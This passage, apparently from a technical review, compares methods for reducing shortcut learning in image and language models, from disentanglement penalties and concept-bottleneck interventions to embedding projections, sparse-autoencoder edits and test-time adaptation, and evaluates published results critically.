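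Wang and colleagues' main evidence that SeLop removes shortcuts is the last row of the table. They passed only the deleted part of the patch vectors through the network, retrained the classifier, and got results not far above chance. Shortcuts and irrelevant features should both do badly on new collections, but only shortcuts should do well on data like the training data. They report this test only for new collections, so the deleted part could be either. The frozen layers may also have performed badly because they had never received such stripped-down input.

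The method also doesn't guarantee that a deleted feature stays out of the prediction, because the projection doesn't change the summary vector that the final classifier reads. That vector has already collected information from the patches in the first half of the network.

The results depend on how much SeLop deletes. Deleting 36 directions at each of 16 layers lowered the AUC on DFDC to 0.713, below that of unmodified CLIP. The researchers appear to have chosen 32 directions and 12 layers by comparing results on the test collections, which makes the reported figures somewhat optimistic. They did not compare SeLop with deleting 32 random directions. That comparison would be informative because random directions also helped ShortcutProbe on chest X-rays.

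## Does separating task and shortcut features during training work?

Latent orthogonalization has to find the shortcut's directions in a network that never learned to keep them apart. Disentanglement tries to keep them apart from the start. The network f divides its latent representation into two parts:

$$f(x)=z=(z_1,z_2)$$

One linear classifier, C₁, predicts the label y from z₁, and another, C₂, predicts the shortcut s from z₂. Training minimizes the average of their two losses plus a penalty D on any dependence between the parts:

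$$\tfrac12\big[\ell(C_1(z_1),y)+\ell(C_2(z_2),s)\big]+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2)$$

In Waterbirds, z₁ should encode the bird and z₂ the background. After training, predictions require only z₁ and its classifier. The method requires a shortcut label for every training image, but not for new ones.

The two classification losses are not enough by themselves, because nothing in them keeps the background out of z₁.

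### Measures of dependence

Distance correlation checks whether images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. For a batch of N images, let A be the table of distances between every pair of z₁ vectors, after subtracting the mean of each row and column and adding back the overall mean. Let B be the same table for z₂. Then

$$\mathrm{dCor}=\left(\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}^2}}\right)^{1/2}$$

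The true distance correlation lies between 0 and 1 and is zero only if the two parts are independent. Ordinary correlation can be zero even when they are dependent. In the previous section, LEACE left the number y − 0.9s, which has zero correlation with the background but can still be used to identify it. Its distance correlation with the background is 0.73.

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is the KL divergence between the real distribution of pairs (z₁, z₂) and the distribution that would result if the parts were independent. Two balanced labels that match in 95% of images share 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. Latent representations rarely have such a simple formula, so *MINE* (2018), short for mutual information neural estimation, trains a second network T to estimate the value:

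$$\mathrm{MI}(z_1,z_2)\;\ge\;\max_T\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{real pairs}}[T]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled pairs}}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

A shuffled pair combines z₁ from one image with z₂ from another. If T can distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones, z₁ and z₂ are dependent. Since the estimate is a lower bound, a poorly trained T makes it too low. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, point out that reducing a lower bound does not necessarily reduce the mutual information itself. Giving T extra training between updates of the main network therefore helps, but it is slow.

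Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions by looking for a smooth function whose average differs as much as possible between them. With a kernel k, which measures how similar two points are, its square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(z_1,z_1')+\mathbb{E}\,k(z_2,z_2')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z_1,z_2')$$

where a prime marks a second, independently chosen image. With a suitable kernel, the value is zero only if z₁ and z₂ have identical distributions.

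Adversarial training uses no split. Both classifiers read the same representation z, and the network tries to make the second one fail:

$$\min_{f,\,C_1}\;\max_{C_2}\;\Big[\ell(C_1(z),y)-\lambda\,\ell(C_2(z),s)\Big]$$

Training usually uses a gradient reversal layer between the network and the second classifier. The layer passes z forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass. Each training step therefore updates the classifier to predict the shortcut from z more accurately, and updates the network to make z less predictive of the shortcut.

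### A comparison on digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested all four methods, with and without rebalancing, on three datasets:

| | Label | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (Morpho-MNIST) | 0–4 or 5–9 | Thin or thick lines |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Fluid around the lungs | Patient's sex |
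| Retinal scans | Drusen (deposits under the retina) | An artificial filter that removes some fine detail |

They selected training images so that the label and the shortcut matched 95% of the time and each was split about evenly. They used three kinds of test set. The original came with the dataset (without the filter, for the retinal scans), the balanced one had no correlation between label and shortcut, and the inverted one had a mismatch between them in 95% of images. For the medical images, they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. In every experiment, z had only four numbers, two for each part.

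The table gives AUCs in per cent on the original, balanced and inverted tests, in that order, averaged over five training runs:

| | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96 / 95 / 88 | 79 / 79 / 46 | 99 / 92 / 74 |
| Rebalancing | 98 / 97 / 97 | 88 / 88 / 84 | 99 / 96 / 90 |
| Distance correlation | 97 / 96 / 92 | 79 / 79 / 49 | 99 / 95 / 88 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 99 / 98 / 98 | 88 / 88 / 85 | 99 / 99 / 98 |
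| MINE | 97 / 96 / 98 | 88 / 88 / 85 | 98 / 97 / 97 |
| MINE, rebalanced | 97 / 96 / 97 | 86 / 86 / 84 | 99 / 98 / 97 |
| MMD | 97 / 96 / 91 | 74 / 74 / 49 | 99 / 94 / 82 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 98 / 97 / 97 | 82 / 82 / 77 | 99 / 97 / 93 |
| Adversarial | 98 / 97 / 96 | 83 / 83 / 64 | 99 / 97 / 93 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 98 / 97 / 96 | 85 / 85 / 72 | 99 / 97 / 92 |

On the inverted chest X-rays, ordinary training scored 46, slightly worse than guessing. Distance correlation raised the score only to 49, while distance correlation and rebalancing together raised it to 85. Müller and Berens describe the two methods as strongly complementary, but rebalancing alone reached 84. Results varied by 4 or 5 points between runs, so distance correlation made no measurable difference to accuracy on these X-rays.

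The evidence for the combination is better on the retinal scans, where it raised the inverted score from 74 to 98 and gave almost the same result in every run. Rebalancing alone averaged 90, with a standard deviation of 9. MINE did well on all three datasets without rebalancing, and adding rebalancing changed its inverted scores by at most a point. Two other penalties made rebalancing less effective on chest X-rays, lowering the inverted score from 84 to 77 with MMD and to 72 with adversarial training.

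An earlier study by the same group, *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024), found a similar order using a larger network, a ResNet-50, on the same chest X-ray task. The inverted scores were 46 for ordinary training, 80 for rebalancing, 88 for MINE, 53 for distance correlation and 67 for adversarial training. On held-out images with the training correlation, MINE lowered the score from 98.5 to 93.8, while distance correlation lowered it only to 98.3.

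The benefit depends on how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label. Müller and Berens varied how often the two matched in training and found no substantial gains on the digits up to 85%. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points on the inverted digits and up to 40 or 50 on the inverted retinal scans. On chest X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. They argue that correlations as strong as 95% occur in practice, citing a collection of COVID-19 X-rays in which almost all the positive cases came from one source.

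MINE's main drawback is its training time. It took 501 minutes to converge on the digits, 52 on the chest X-rays and 76 on the retinal scans. Distance correlation with rebalancing took 3, 3 and 10 minutes, and rebalancing alone took 1, 2 and 6.

### Shortcut information that remains

A good score on the inverted test does not mean that z₁ is free of the shortcut. Müller and Berens tested this by predicting the shortcut for each balanced test image from the 30 images with the most similar z₁. This test also picks up non-linear information. The accuracies in per cent, where 50 is chance, were:

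| | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80 | 85 | 84 |
| Rebalancing | 84 | 67 | 80 |
| Distance correlation | 64 | 76 | 77 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 52 | 54 | 55 |
| MINE | 48 | 52 | 53 |
| MMD | 72 | 82 | 88 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 98 | 60 | 96 |
| Adversarial | 59 | 69 | 76 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 55 | 61 | 65 |

Rebalancing raised the inverted score on the digits from 88 to 97, yet line thickness was slightly easier to read from z₁ than after ordinary training. The final classifier must have learned to give thickness little weight, as happens in last-layer retraining. This causes no trouble while that classifier stays in place, but the shortcut can return if someone fits a new final layer to the same representation using biased data.

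Distance correlation with rebalancing, and MINE with or without rebalancing, removed nearly all the readable information. On chest X-rays, this is the only clear advantage of combining feature separation with rebalancing over rebalancing alone. Removing this information may be harder in larger representations, since z₁ had only two numbers here. With distance correlation and rebalancing, the points in z₁ collapsed onto a line, so the network was effectively using only one number.

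### Independence conflicts with correlated labels

Distance correlation probably needs rebalancing because the penalty conflicts with the classification losses when the labels are correlated. In the chest X-ray training data, fluid and sex match in 95% of images. If z₁ predicted the fluid perfectly and z₂ predicted the sex perfectly, the two parts would share at least the 0.71 bits of information that the labels share. Funke and colleagues prove more generally that if the labels are dependent and the parts are independent, at least one part must lack some information about its own label.

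They illustrate the damage with two quantities that have a correlation of 0.8 in training. The model receives a noisy measurement of each, x₁ and x₂, and has to estimate both quantities. The table shows the share of variance the estimates explain:

| | No penalty | Independent parts | Conditionally independent parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, correlation 0.8 | 91.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% |
| Test data, correlation 0 | 87.6% | 65.0% | 90.9% |
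| Estimate of the first quantity | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ | x₁ |

Without a penalty, the model uses the second measurement to compensate for noise in the first, but this stops working when the correlation disappears. A penalty that enforces full independence makes the model subtract the second measurement instead, as LEACE did when it turned y into y − 0.9s.

The last column shows their solution. It allows z₁ and z₂ to share whatever the labels share and penalizes only the rest:

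$$I(z_1;z_2\mid y)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(z_1;z_2\mid s)=0$$

where I is mutual information. In practice, they shuffle z₂ only among examples with the same label, then among examples with the same shortcut value, and train the network until a second network can't tell real pairs from shuffled ones. They tested this on CelebA photographs in which most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not. An ordinary model failed on 49% of the men who weren't smiling, compared with 25% for theirs. The computation grows with the number of labels and values, and the shuffling works only for labels with distinct categories.

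Rebalancing also avoids the conflict, by making the labels independent before the penalty is applied. That explains why distance correlation improved so much, but not why MINE succeeded on correlated data. In the 2024 results, MINE lost nearly 5 points on data like the training data, while distance correlation lost almost nothing, so the distance correlation penalty may have been too weak to change the model. Model selection could have contributed to this, because both studies kept the version with the lowest validation loss, and without rebalancing the shortcut still worked on the validation data.

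### Why MMD did badly

Müller and Berens suggest that MMD may be sensitive to how the features are distributed, and say this needs more study. A simpler explanation is that their penalty compares the distribution of z₁ with the distribution of z₂. This rewards the network for making the two distributions similar, but doesn't measure whether z₁ and z₂ depend on each other.

Suppose z₁ is +1 for patients with fluid and −1 for the others, and z₂ is +1 for men and −1 for women. Each takes both values equally often, so their distributions are identical and the penalty is zero, even though z₁ and z₂ are equal in 95% of images. The penalty would also be zero if both parts contained only the patient's sex. But it would be positive if z₁ and z₂ were independent and had different averages.

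The penalty therefore does nothing to stop the network from copying the shortcut into z₁. This may have happened on the digits and retinal scans, where the shortcut could still be predicted from z₁ with 98% and 96% accuracy after rebalancing with MMD. On the chest X-rays, the accuracy was only 60%.

MMD can measure the dependence between z₁ and z₂ by comparing real pairs (z₁, z₂) with pairs in which the two are drawn independently. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012) prove in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* that distance covariance, the unscaled form of distance correlation, is an MMD of this kind.

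Another valid use compares one representation across the values of the shortcut. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) penalizes the MMD between the distributions of representations for examples with s = 0 and s = 1. If these distributions are identical, the representation is independent of the shortcut. The method also weights the examples, in both the loss and the penalty, so that label and shortcut become independent.

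Their argument for combining the two is that each has a weakness the other corrects. Weights alone would remove the dependence given unlimited data, but they make training noisy. The penalty reduces that noise, but without the weights it pushes the model away from the correct solution. In their main medical test, the task was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and 90% of the women in the training data had it while 90% of the men did not. These are the AUCs in per cent:

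| | Data like the training data | Correlation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71 | 62 |
| Weights only | 86 | 69 |
| MMD penalty only | 75 | 70 |
| Weights and MMD penalty | 85 | 75 |

The combination gained 6 points over the weights alone after the shift and lost about one point when there was no shift. Makar and colleagues also chose their model more carefully. They first discarded every candidate whose weighted MMD on validation data was significantly above zero, then compared the accuracy of the rest.

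### When the shortcut never fails in training

*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) presents splitting the representation as an alternative to reweighting, which can't help when the shortcut always matches the label in training. But a split based on labels has the same problem. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, the bird label y and the background label s are identical, so both classifiers learn the same task and nothing determines which part of the representation should encode the bird.

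The paper gets around this by assuming that latent dimensions containing the shortcut correlate more strongly with the label than those containing core features. This assumption holds in the example where the shortcut is right 95% of the time and the core feature 80%. It would fail on Waterbirds if the network represented the birds accurately, because the bird always gives the right label.

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SupER, which uses outside information instead. SupER uses CLIP to find the part of each image that matches a general description such as "a bird". It trains one half of the representation to rely on that region and the other half to rely on the rest of the image, then discards the second half's classifier. The method doesn't need shortcut labels, but someone has to supply the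 general description.

On a version of Waterbirds where the background always matched the bird in training, SupER's worst-group accuracy was 79.7%. Ordinary training reached 46.4%, and four methods that use group labels reached between 48.2% and 57.0%. SupER came close to the 83.0% scored by a model trained and tested on birds with the background removed. On the usual version, where the background matches the bird in 95% of training images, SupER scored 84.4%, compared with 89.7% for last-layer retraining with group labels.

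The results depend on the description and on how strongly the method separates the features. On Spawrious, the dataset of dog breeds, replacing "dog" with "animal" in the description lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 4.8 points. Liu and colleagues also found that moderate pressure towards independent features helped but strong pressure did harm. Because CLIP guides the method with image regions, the method would probably not help with a shortcut such as a patient's sex, which affects the whole X-ray.

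### The angle between two probes

For language models, Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, penalizes a simpler quantity. One linear probe predicts the task label from a layer's representation and another predicts the shortcut. If their weight vectors are w_c and w_s, the measure is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

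$$\mathrm{CDRE}=\frac{|w_c^\top w_s|}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert w_s\rVert}$$

The name stands for correlation-dependent representational entanglement. A value near zero means the two directions are almost at right angles. During fine-tuning, the penalty discourages the last layer's representations from varying along both directions together.

Singh tested this on two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, with a shortcut that held in 99% of the training examples. In the first task, the models had to tell positive from negative film-review sentences, and the negative ones were in capital letters. In another version, a prefix named one speaker for positive sentences and a second speaker for negative ones. The third task used MNLI, where shared words predicted entailment. Accuracies in per cent on test data without the shortcut correlation were:

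| | Ordinary training | CDRE penalty | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Llama | 69.6 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Capitals, Gemma | 61.2 | 71.2 | 62.7 |
| Shared words, Llama | 80.2 | 90.2 | 81.6 |
| Shared words, Gemma | 81.3 | 91.3 | 81.6 |
| Speaker prefix, Llama | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.1 |
| Speaker prefix, Gemma | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.9 |

Just Train Twice had little to work with in the first task, because Llama's first training run made only 7 mistakes on 10,000 examples.

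The penalty did not help with the speaker prefix. Singh's explanation is that the task and shortcut directions were already nearly at right angles after ordinary training, when CDRE was below 0.01 for both models, compared with 0.28 and 0.23 for the capitals. Singh takes a low CDRE to mean that the shortcut is present but mostly harmless, yet Llama's accuracy still fell by 14 points when the prefix was missing. A final layer can give weight to two directions at right angles, so a model with a low CDRE can still rely on the shortcut. The curves recorded during training also weaken the case for CDRE as a warning sign, because Llama's values were roughly 0.1 to 0.15 for both the speaker prefix and the shared words.

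The four gains are weak evidence. All the comparisons of the penalty used a single random seed, and the reported gains are all exactly 10.0 points, across two models and two tasks. Each test used 2,000 examples, so chance alone should have made the gains differ by about a point. Such close agreement would be very unlikely even if the true effect were always the same.

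## What can be corrected at inference time without retraining?

The methods described so far change the training data or the model's parameters. People who use a finished model often can't do either, because they lack the data, the computing budget or access to the parameters. They can still change the model's input, edit its internal state while it runs, or adjust its output.

### Correcting concepts and switching them off

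A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "hooked beak", and then computes the label from them. A person can therefore correct a concept that the model got wrong in one image, or set a concept's contribution to zero for every image.

Correcting a model's predicted concepts by hand can greatly improve its accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled concepts. Adding noise to the test images cut the accuracy of a plain concept bottleneck model from 71.0% to 14.4%. Supplying the true values for a random 20% of the concept groups raised it to 38.3%, and supplying 40% raised it to 77.6%. With every concept corrected, accuracy was 98.0% on both noisy and clean images.

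Many newer concept models add a side path that carries information past the concepts, because a list of concepts rarely covers everything that matters. With every concept corrected, one such model reached 88.1% on clean images but only 50.3% on noisy ones. The noise had also corrupted the side path, which the corrections didn't reach. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. Their own model reduces the influence of the side path when its concept predictions are uncertain.

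The computation takes about 1.5 milliseconds per image, but an expert also has to look at each image, which takes much longer. A correct value for a core concept is useful whether the shortcut holds, disappears or reverses. But correcting a concept that is itself a shortcut can do harm. If a model fails to detect the lake behind a landbird, correcting that concept makes the model more likely to predict "waterbird".

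When a concept is a shortcut, the better option is to switch it off. This adds no work per query and only requires someone to recognise the shortcut in the list of concepts. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, point out that this can fail because the remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, or because the model may have relied on the shortcut so heavily that it performs badly without it.

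*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) reports the second problem in photographs of objects. Most beds in the training images appeared with cats, while those in the test images appeared with dogs. Switching off the "cat" concept cut a linear model's accuracy on beds from 78% to 0%. The model had no other usable evidence for beds, and an inference-time correction can't supply a core feature that a model never learned. A non-linear version fell only from 87% to 82%. Across six shifts of this kind, switching off the shortcut never raised either model's overall accuracy by more than 0.4 points.

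They also tested a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird in training. The accuracies in per cent were:

| | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear model | 99.6 | 58.0 | 34.9 | 89.3 |
| – background concepts off | 100.0 | 97.7 | 11.7 | 36.1 |
| – retrained on bird concepts | 98.9 | 68.1 | 41.3 | 82.7 |
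| Linear model | 99.7 | 61.2 | 22.1 | 88.3 |
| – background concepts off | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| – retrained on bird concepts | 99.6 | 74.5 | 35.2 | 77.3 |

Without its background concepts, the non-linear model predicted "landbird" far too often. The water concepts had contributed part of the "waterbird" score, and the decision threshold stayed the same after they were removed. Retraining on the bird concepts fixed this and improved performance on both minority groups.

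The linear model's figures match a rule that uses only the background. Bénard and colleagues interpret the result as a classifier with no signal left, but a classifier that always gave the same answer would get every waterbird or every landbird right. Either the remaining bird concepts still contained information about the background, which would be the first of Enouen and Galhotra's problems, or the published figures contain an error.

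A concept bottleneck can also reduce reliance on a shortcut before anyone intervenes. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested this with TravelingBirds, a dataset in which each species has its own type of background in training and a different one in testing. Concept models did better than standard ones. Many species share a concept such as wing colour, so it appears against many backgrounds in the training data. This protection should be weaker in Waterbirds, which has only two classes.

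### Removing shortcuts from image-text embeddings

Models such as CLIP represent images and text as vectors, called embeddings, in the same space. To classify a bird, a program compares the image's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a waterbird" and picks the closest caption. The model isn't trained further for this task, so any shortcut it learned in its original training remains.

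A larger model does not reliably solve the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public image-text models. The rank correlation between a model's size and its accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet. For worst-group accuracy, it was 0.48 on CelebA, which has one shortcut, and 0.05 on UrbanCars, which has two. When only the size differed, larger models scored an average of 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, although about half scored higher.

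Several methods remove the shortcut's directions from the embeddings, using the projection described in the section on latent orthogonalization. In 2023, Ching-Yao Chuang and colleagues found these directions from text alone, by embedding descriptions of the shortcut such as "a photo with a water background". They then removed the directions from the embeddings of the class captions. This has to be done only once, so it adds no computation per query.

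RoboShot, which Dyah Adila and colleagues published in 2024, doesn't require the user to know the shortcut. It uses a language model to suggest which features might mislead the classifier and which should help. It then removes the misleading directions from each image's embedding and strengthens the helpful ones, which takes a few vector operations per image. Across nine image and text tasks, it raised worst-group accuracy by an average of about 16 points. *PRISM* (2025), which also finds shortcuts with a language model, reports that unmodified CLIP has an average accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds but a worst-group accuracy of 36.4%, which leaves plenty of room for such gains.

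If the projection removes the shortcut completely, a change in the correlation no longer affects the predictions. But the projection also removes useful evidence when the correlation still holds, and it can damage the class description. The embedding of "waterbird", for instance, probably overlaps with that of "water" because water is part of the word's meaning.

Choosing a different model may help more than a projection. Sarridis and colleagues found three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet but had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The models also differed in design, though the researchers attribute the gap to filtering alone.

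### Switching off features inside a language model

The internal activations of a language model don't come with names, but a sparse autoencoder can make them easier to read. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector a as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands:

$$a=b+\sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i+\varepsilon$$

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(a) is how active it is, b is a constant and ε is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. A person can often tell what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most. To switch off a set S of features, a program subtracts their contributions:

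$$a'=a-\sum_{i\in S}f_i(a)\,d_i$$

In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT, a method based on this. They trained a classifier on a small language model's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. On balanced test data, the classifier got the profession right 62% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time.

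The researchers inspected the features with the largest effect on the classifier's output and switched off those they judged irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy rose to 88%, and worst-group accuracy rose from 24% to 76%. Refitting the classifier on the edited activations, still with the biased data, raised these figures to 93% and 89%. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 93% and 92%. The edit alone therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy, but refitting raised worst-group accuracy by another 13 points.

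SHIFT needs no group labels, and nobody has to name the shortcut in advance. But someone has to train an autoencoder for each layer involved and judge dozens of features by hand, and each query must also pass through those autoencoders at inference. If a text contains no sign of gender, the gender features are inactive and the subtraction changes nothing. If the correlation reverses, the edited model should be misled less because it has less information about gender. Some of that information may remain in the reconstruction error ε, which no named feature captures.

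### Subtracting what the shortcut alone predicts

Another approach leaves the model's internal state alone and corrects its output. It requires a second prediction, made from the shortcut s without the rest of the input x:

$$\text{corrected score}(y)=\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid s)$$

Suppose a model has to answer "What colour is the banana?" about a picture of a green banana. Most bananas in the training data are yellow, so the question alone suggests "yellow":

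| | Yellow | Green | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and picture | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Question alone | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| After subtraction | 10% | 81% | 9% |

The last row turns the corrected scores back into probabilities. "Green" comes out highest because the picture made it six times as likely as it was from the question alone. But if the picture is too dark to show the colour, and the model gives 78%, 8% and 14%, the same subtraction makes "green" the most likely answer at 46%, although the banana is probably yellow.

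In 2021, Yulei Niu and colleagues used a related subtraction for answering questions about pictures. They trained a question-only branch alongside the main model, as in the product of experts described earlier, and subtracted its effect at inference, so only the subtraction step requires no training. Accuracy rose from 38.5% to 55.1% on VQA-CP, where the usual answers differ between training and test, but fell from 63.1% to 60.9% on the ordinary version of the dataset, where they are the same.

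The user has to know the shortcut well enough to build a model that uses only the shortcut as input, and that model has to run on every query. It is usually small, so it adds little computation. The next section covers similar subtractions that can correct the scores of reward models.

### Adjusting to a new correlation

A fixed subtraction assumes that the shortcut has become uninformative. In the two-cue example, the model's score is 1.39c + 2.94s, and subtracting 2.94s leaves only the core feature. The table shows the accuracy when the shortcut is right 95%, 50% or 5% of the time:

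| | 95% | 50% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Fixed subtraction | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Shortcut reweighted for the new data | 95% | 80% | 95% |

Like balancing, the fixed subtraction lowers accuracy by 15 points if the correlation hasn't changed. It can do much more damage if it no longer fits the model. Suppose an updated model gives the shortcut a weight of only 1, but its users keep subtracting 2.94. The remaining weight of −1.94 outweighs the core feature, so the model predicts the opposite of what the shortcut indicates. Where the shortcut is still right 95% of the time, accuracy falls to 5%.

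The last row of the table is the idea behind a method that Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, proposed. Their model predicts the label and the shortcut together, so for Waterbirds it gives a probability for each of the four groups. A correction then replaces the group shares of the training data with those of the new data:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y,s\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{train}}(y,s\mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y,s)}{p_{\text{train}}(y,s)}$$

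In the Waterbirds training set, 73% of the images are landbirds on land and 1.2% are waterbirds on land. In the test set, the shares are 39% and 11%. The correction therefore multiplies the probability of "landbird on land" by about 0.53 and that of "waterbird on land" by about 9.5. If the model originally gave an image an 80% probability of "landbird on land" and a 20% probability of "waterbird on land", the corrected probability of "waterbird" is 82%.

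The new shares are unknown, so the method estimates them from unlabelled images. It starts with the training shares, corrects the predictions for a batch of images, and averages the corrected predictions to get the next estimate, repeating until the estimate settles. This works only if the original probabilities are accurate, so Sun and colleagues calibrate the model first.

They tested the method on coloured digits and on chest X-rays in which the patient's sex was correlated with fluid around the lungs. They trained each model with a strong correlation, then tested it at 21 strengths, from complete agreement to complete reversal. The accuracy of the ordinarily trained model fell steadily as the correlation moved away from its training value, while the accuracy of methods that ignore the shortcut stayed nearly constant. The adapted model matched those methods when the correlation was zero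 and did better when it was strong in either direction, as in the table.

On Waterbirds, the method's average accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 93.2% for ordinary training and 93.5% for subsampling the groups. But on CivilComments, it was 3 points below ordinary training. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had an advantage there because the largest group was even more common in the test data.

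The correction takes almost no computation, but it requires shortcut labels in training and a batch of test images from the same source (64 or 512 in Sun and colleagues' experiments). It also assumes that the images within each group look the same as they did in training, so a new camera could make the estimates wrong. The correction deliberately uses the shortcut, which they acknowledge may be unacceptable or even forbidden when the shortcut is a patient's sex or race.

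### Changing the prompt or the examples

Users of a language model can often change only the prompt. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), distinguishes shortcuts the model learned in training, such as a preference for certain answers, from those it picks up from examples in the prompt. If every example that mentions a city is labelled negative and every one that mentions a country is labelled positive, the model may label a new sentence negative because it mentions a city.

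The remedy for the second kind is to choose examples in which cities and countries appear equally often with both labels, which is a small version of rebalancing. This requires knowing the shortcut, and the examples make each query longer. The balanced examples should have little effect on a new input that doesn't mention a place, and they don't push the model toward the wrong label if the correlation reverses. But a few examples can't balance many shortcuts at once, and performance also depends on their order. Song and colleagues cite experiments in which reordering the same examples moved performance from near the best known result to random guessing.

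In 2021, Tony Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction, similar to the subtraction above, for a model's general preference for some answers over others. They replace the input with a meaningless one such as "N/A" and measure the probability the model gives each answer. Suppose it gives "positive" 70% for "N/A" and 60% for a real review. Dividing each of the review's probabilities by the matching one for "N/A", then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives "negative" 61%. This raised the accuracy of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, by up to 30 percentage points on some tasks. It takes one extra query per prompt, and the result can be reused for later inputs. But the correction is the same for every input, so it can't remove the effect of a cue that appears in only some of them, and it can over-correct if one answer really is more common.

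Song and colleagues report that larger language models were often more prone to shortcuts, perhaps because they learn more from the examples in a prompt. Their evidence comes from models from 2024 or earlier, so the finding may not apply to current ones.

Prompts can also be adjusted automatically for image-text models. *BiPrompt* (2026) does this on both the image and the text side. On three datasets with known shortcuts, including Waterbirds, it reports the highest worst-group accuracy among the methods it compares. On three more natural datasets, it beat the best earlier method by an average of 1.9 points.

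### Test-time adaptation can strengthen a shortcut

Test-time adaptation goes a step further and updates some of the model's parameters on unlabelled test data. It needs neither the original training data nor any knowledge of the shortcut. Tent, a widely used method, adjusts only the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. It makes the predictions more confident by minimizing their entropy:

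$$H(x)=-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x)$$

Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that minimizing entropy is simple and takes little compute but assumes that confident predictions are usually correct.

A shortcut can break that assumption. In the two-cue example, suppose the shortcut has become uninformative, so the cues agree in half of the test images. Where they agree, the score has size 4.33. Where they disagree, it has size 1.56 and the shortcut decides the answer. Minimizing entropy increases a score m with a force proportional to

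$$|m|\,\sigma(m)\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

This is 0.06 where the cues agree and 0.22 where they disagree. Where they disagree, the model becomes more confident by relying more on the shortcut and less on the core feature. Averaged over all images, the first update raises the shortcut's weight in proportion to 0.14 and lowers the core feature's weight in proportion to 0.08, and without labels nothing counteracts this.

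*Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) reports that minimizing entropy in an image-text model lowered the average entropy of correct predictions by 0.50 and of wrong predictions by 0.44. The model's confidence therefore rose almost as much for wrong predictions as for correct ones.

Some methods try to avoid the problem by adapting only to confident predictions. But *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) found that in the worst group of Waterbirds, the most confident quarter of predictions was the least accurate. The paper's method, DeYO, also cuts each image into patches, shuffles them and checks how much the model's confidence drops. A large drop suggests that the prediction depended on the object's shape, so DeYO gives that image more influence on the adaptation.

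Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, extended this with DualTTA, which also makes the model less confident on images it has probably misclassified. Their results in per cent include two methods that select confident predictions, SAR and EATA:

| | Coloured MNIST, average | Coloured MNIST, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
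|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.5 | 20.1 | 81.8 | 62.9 |
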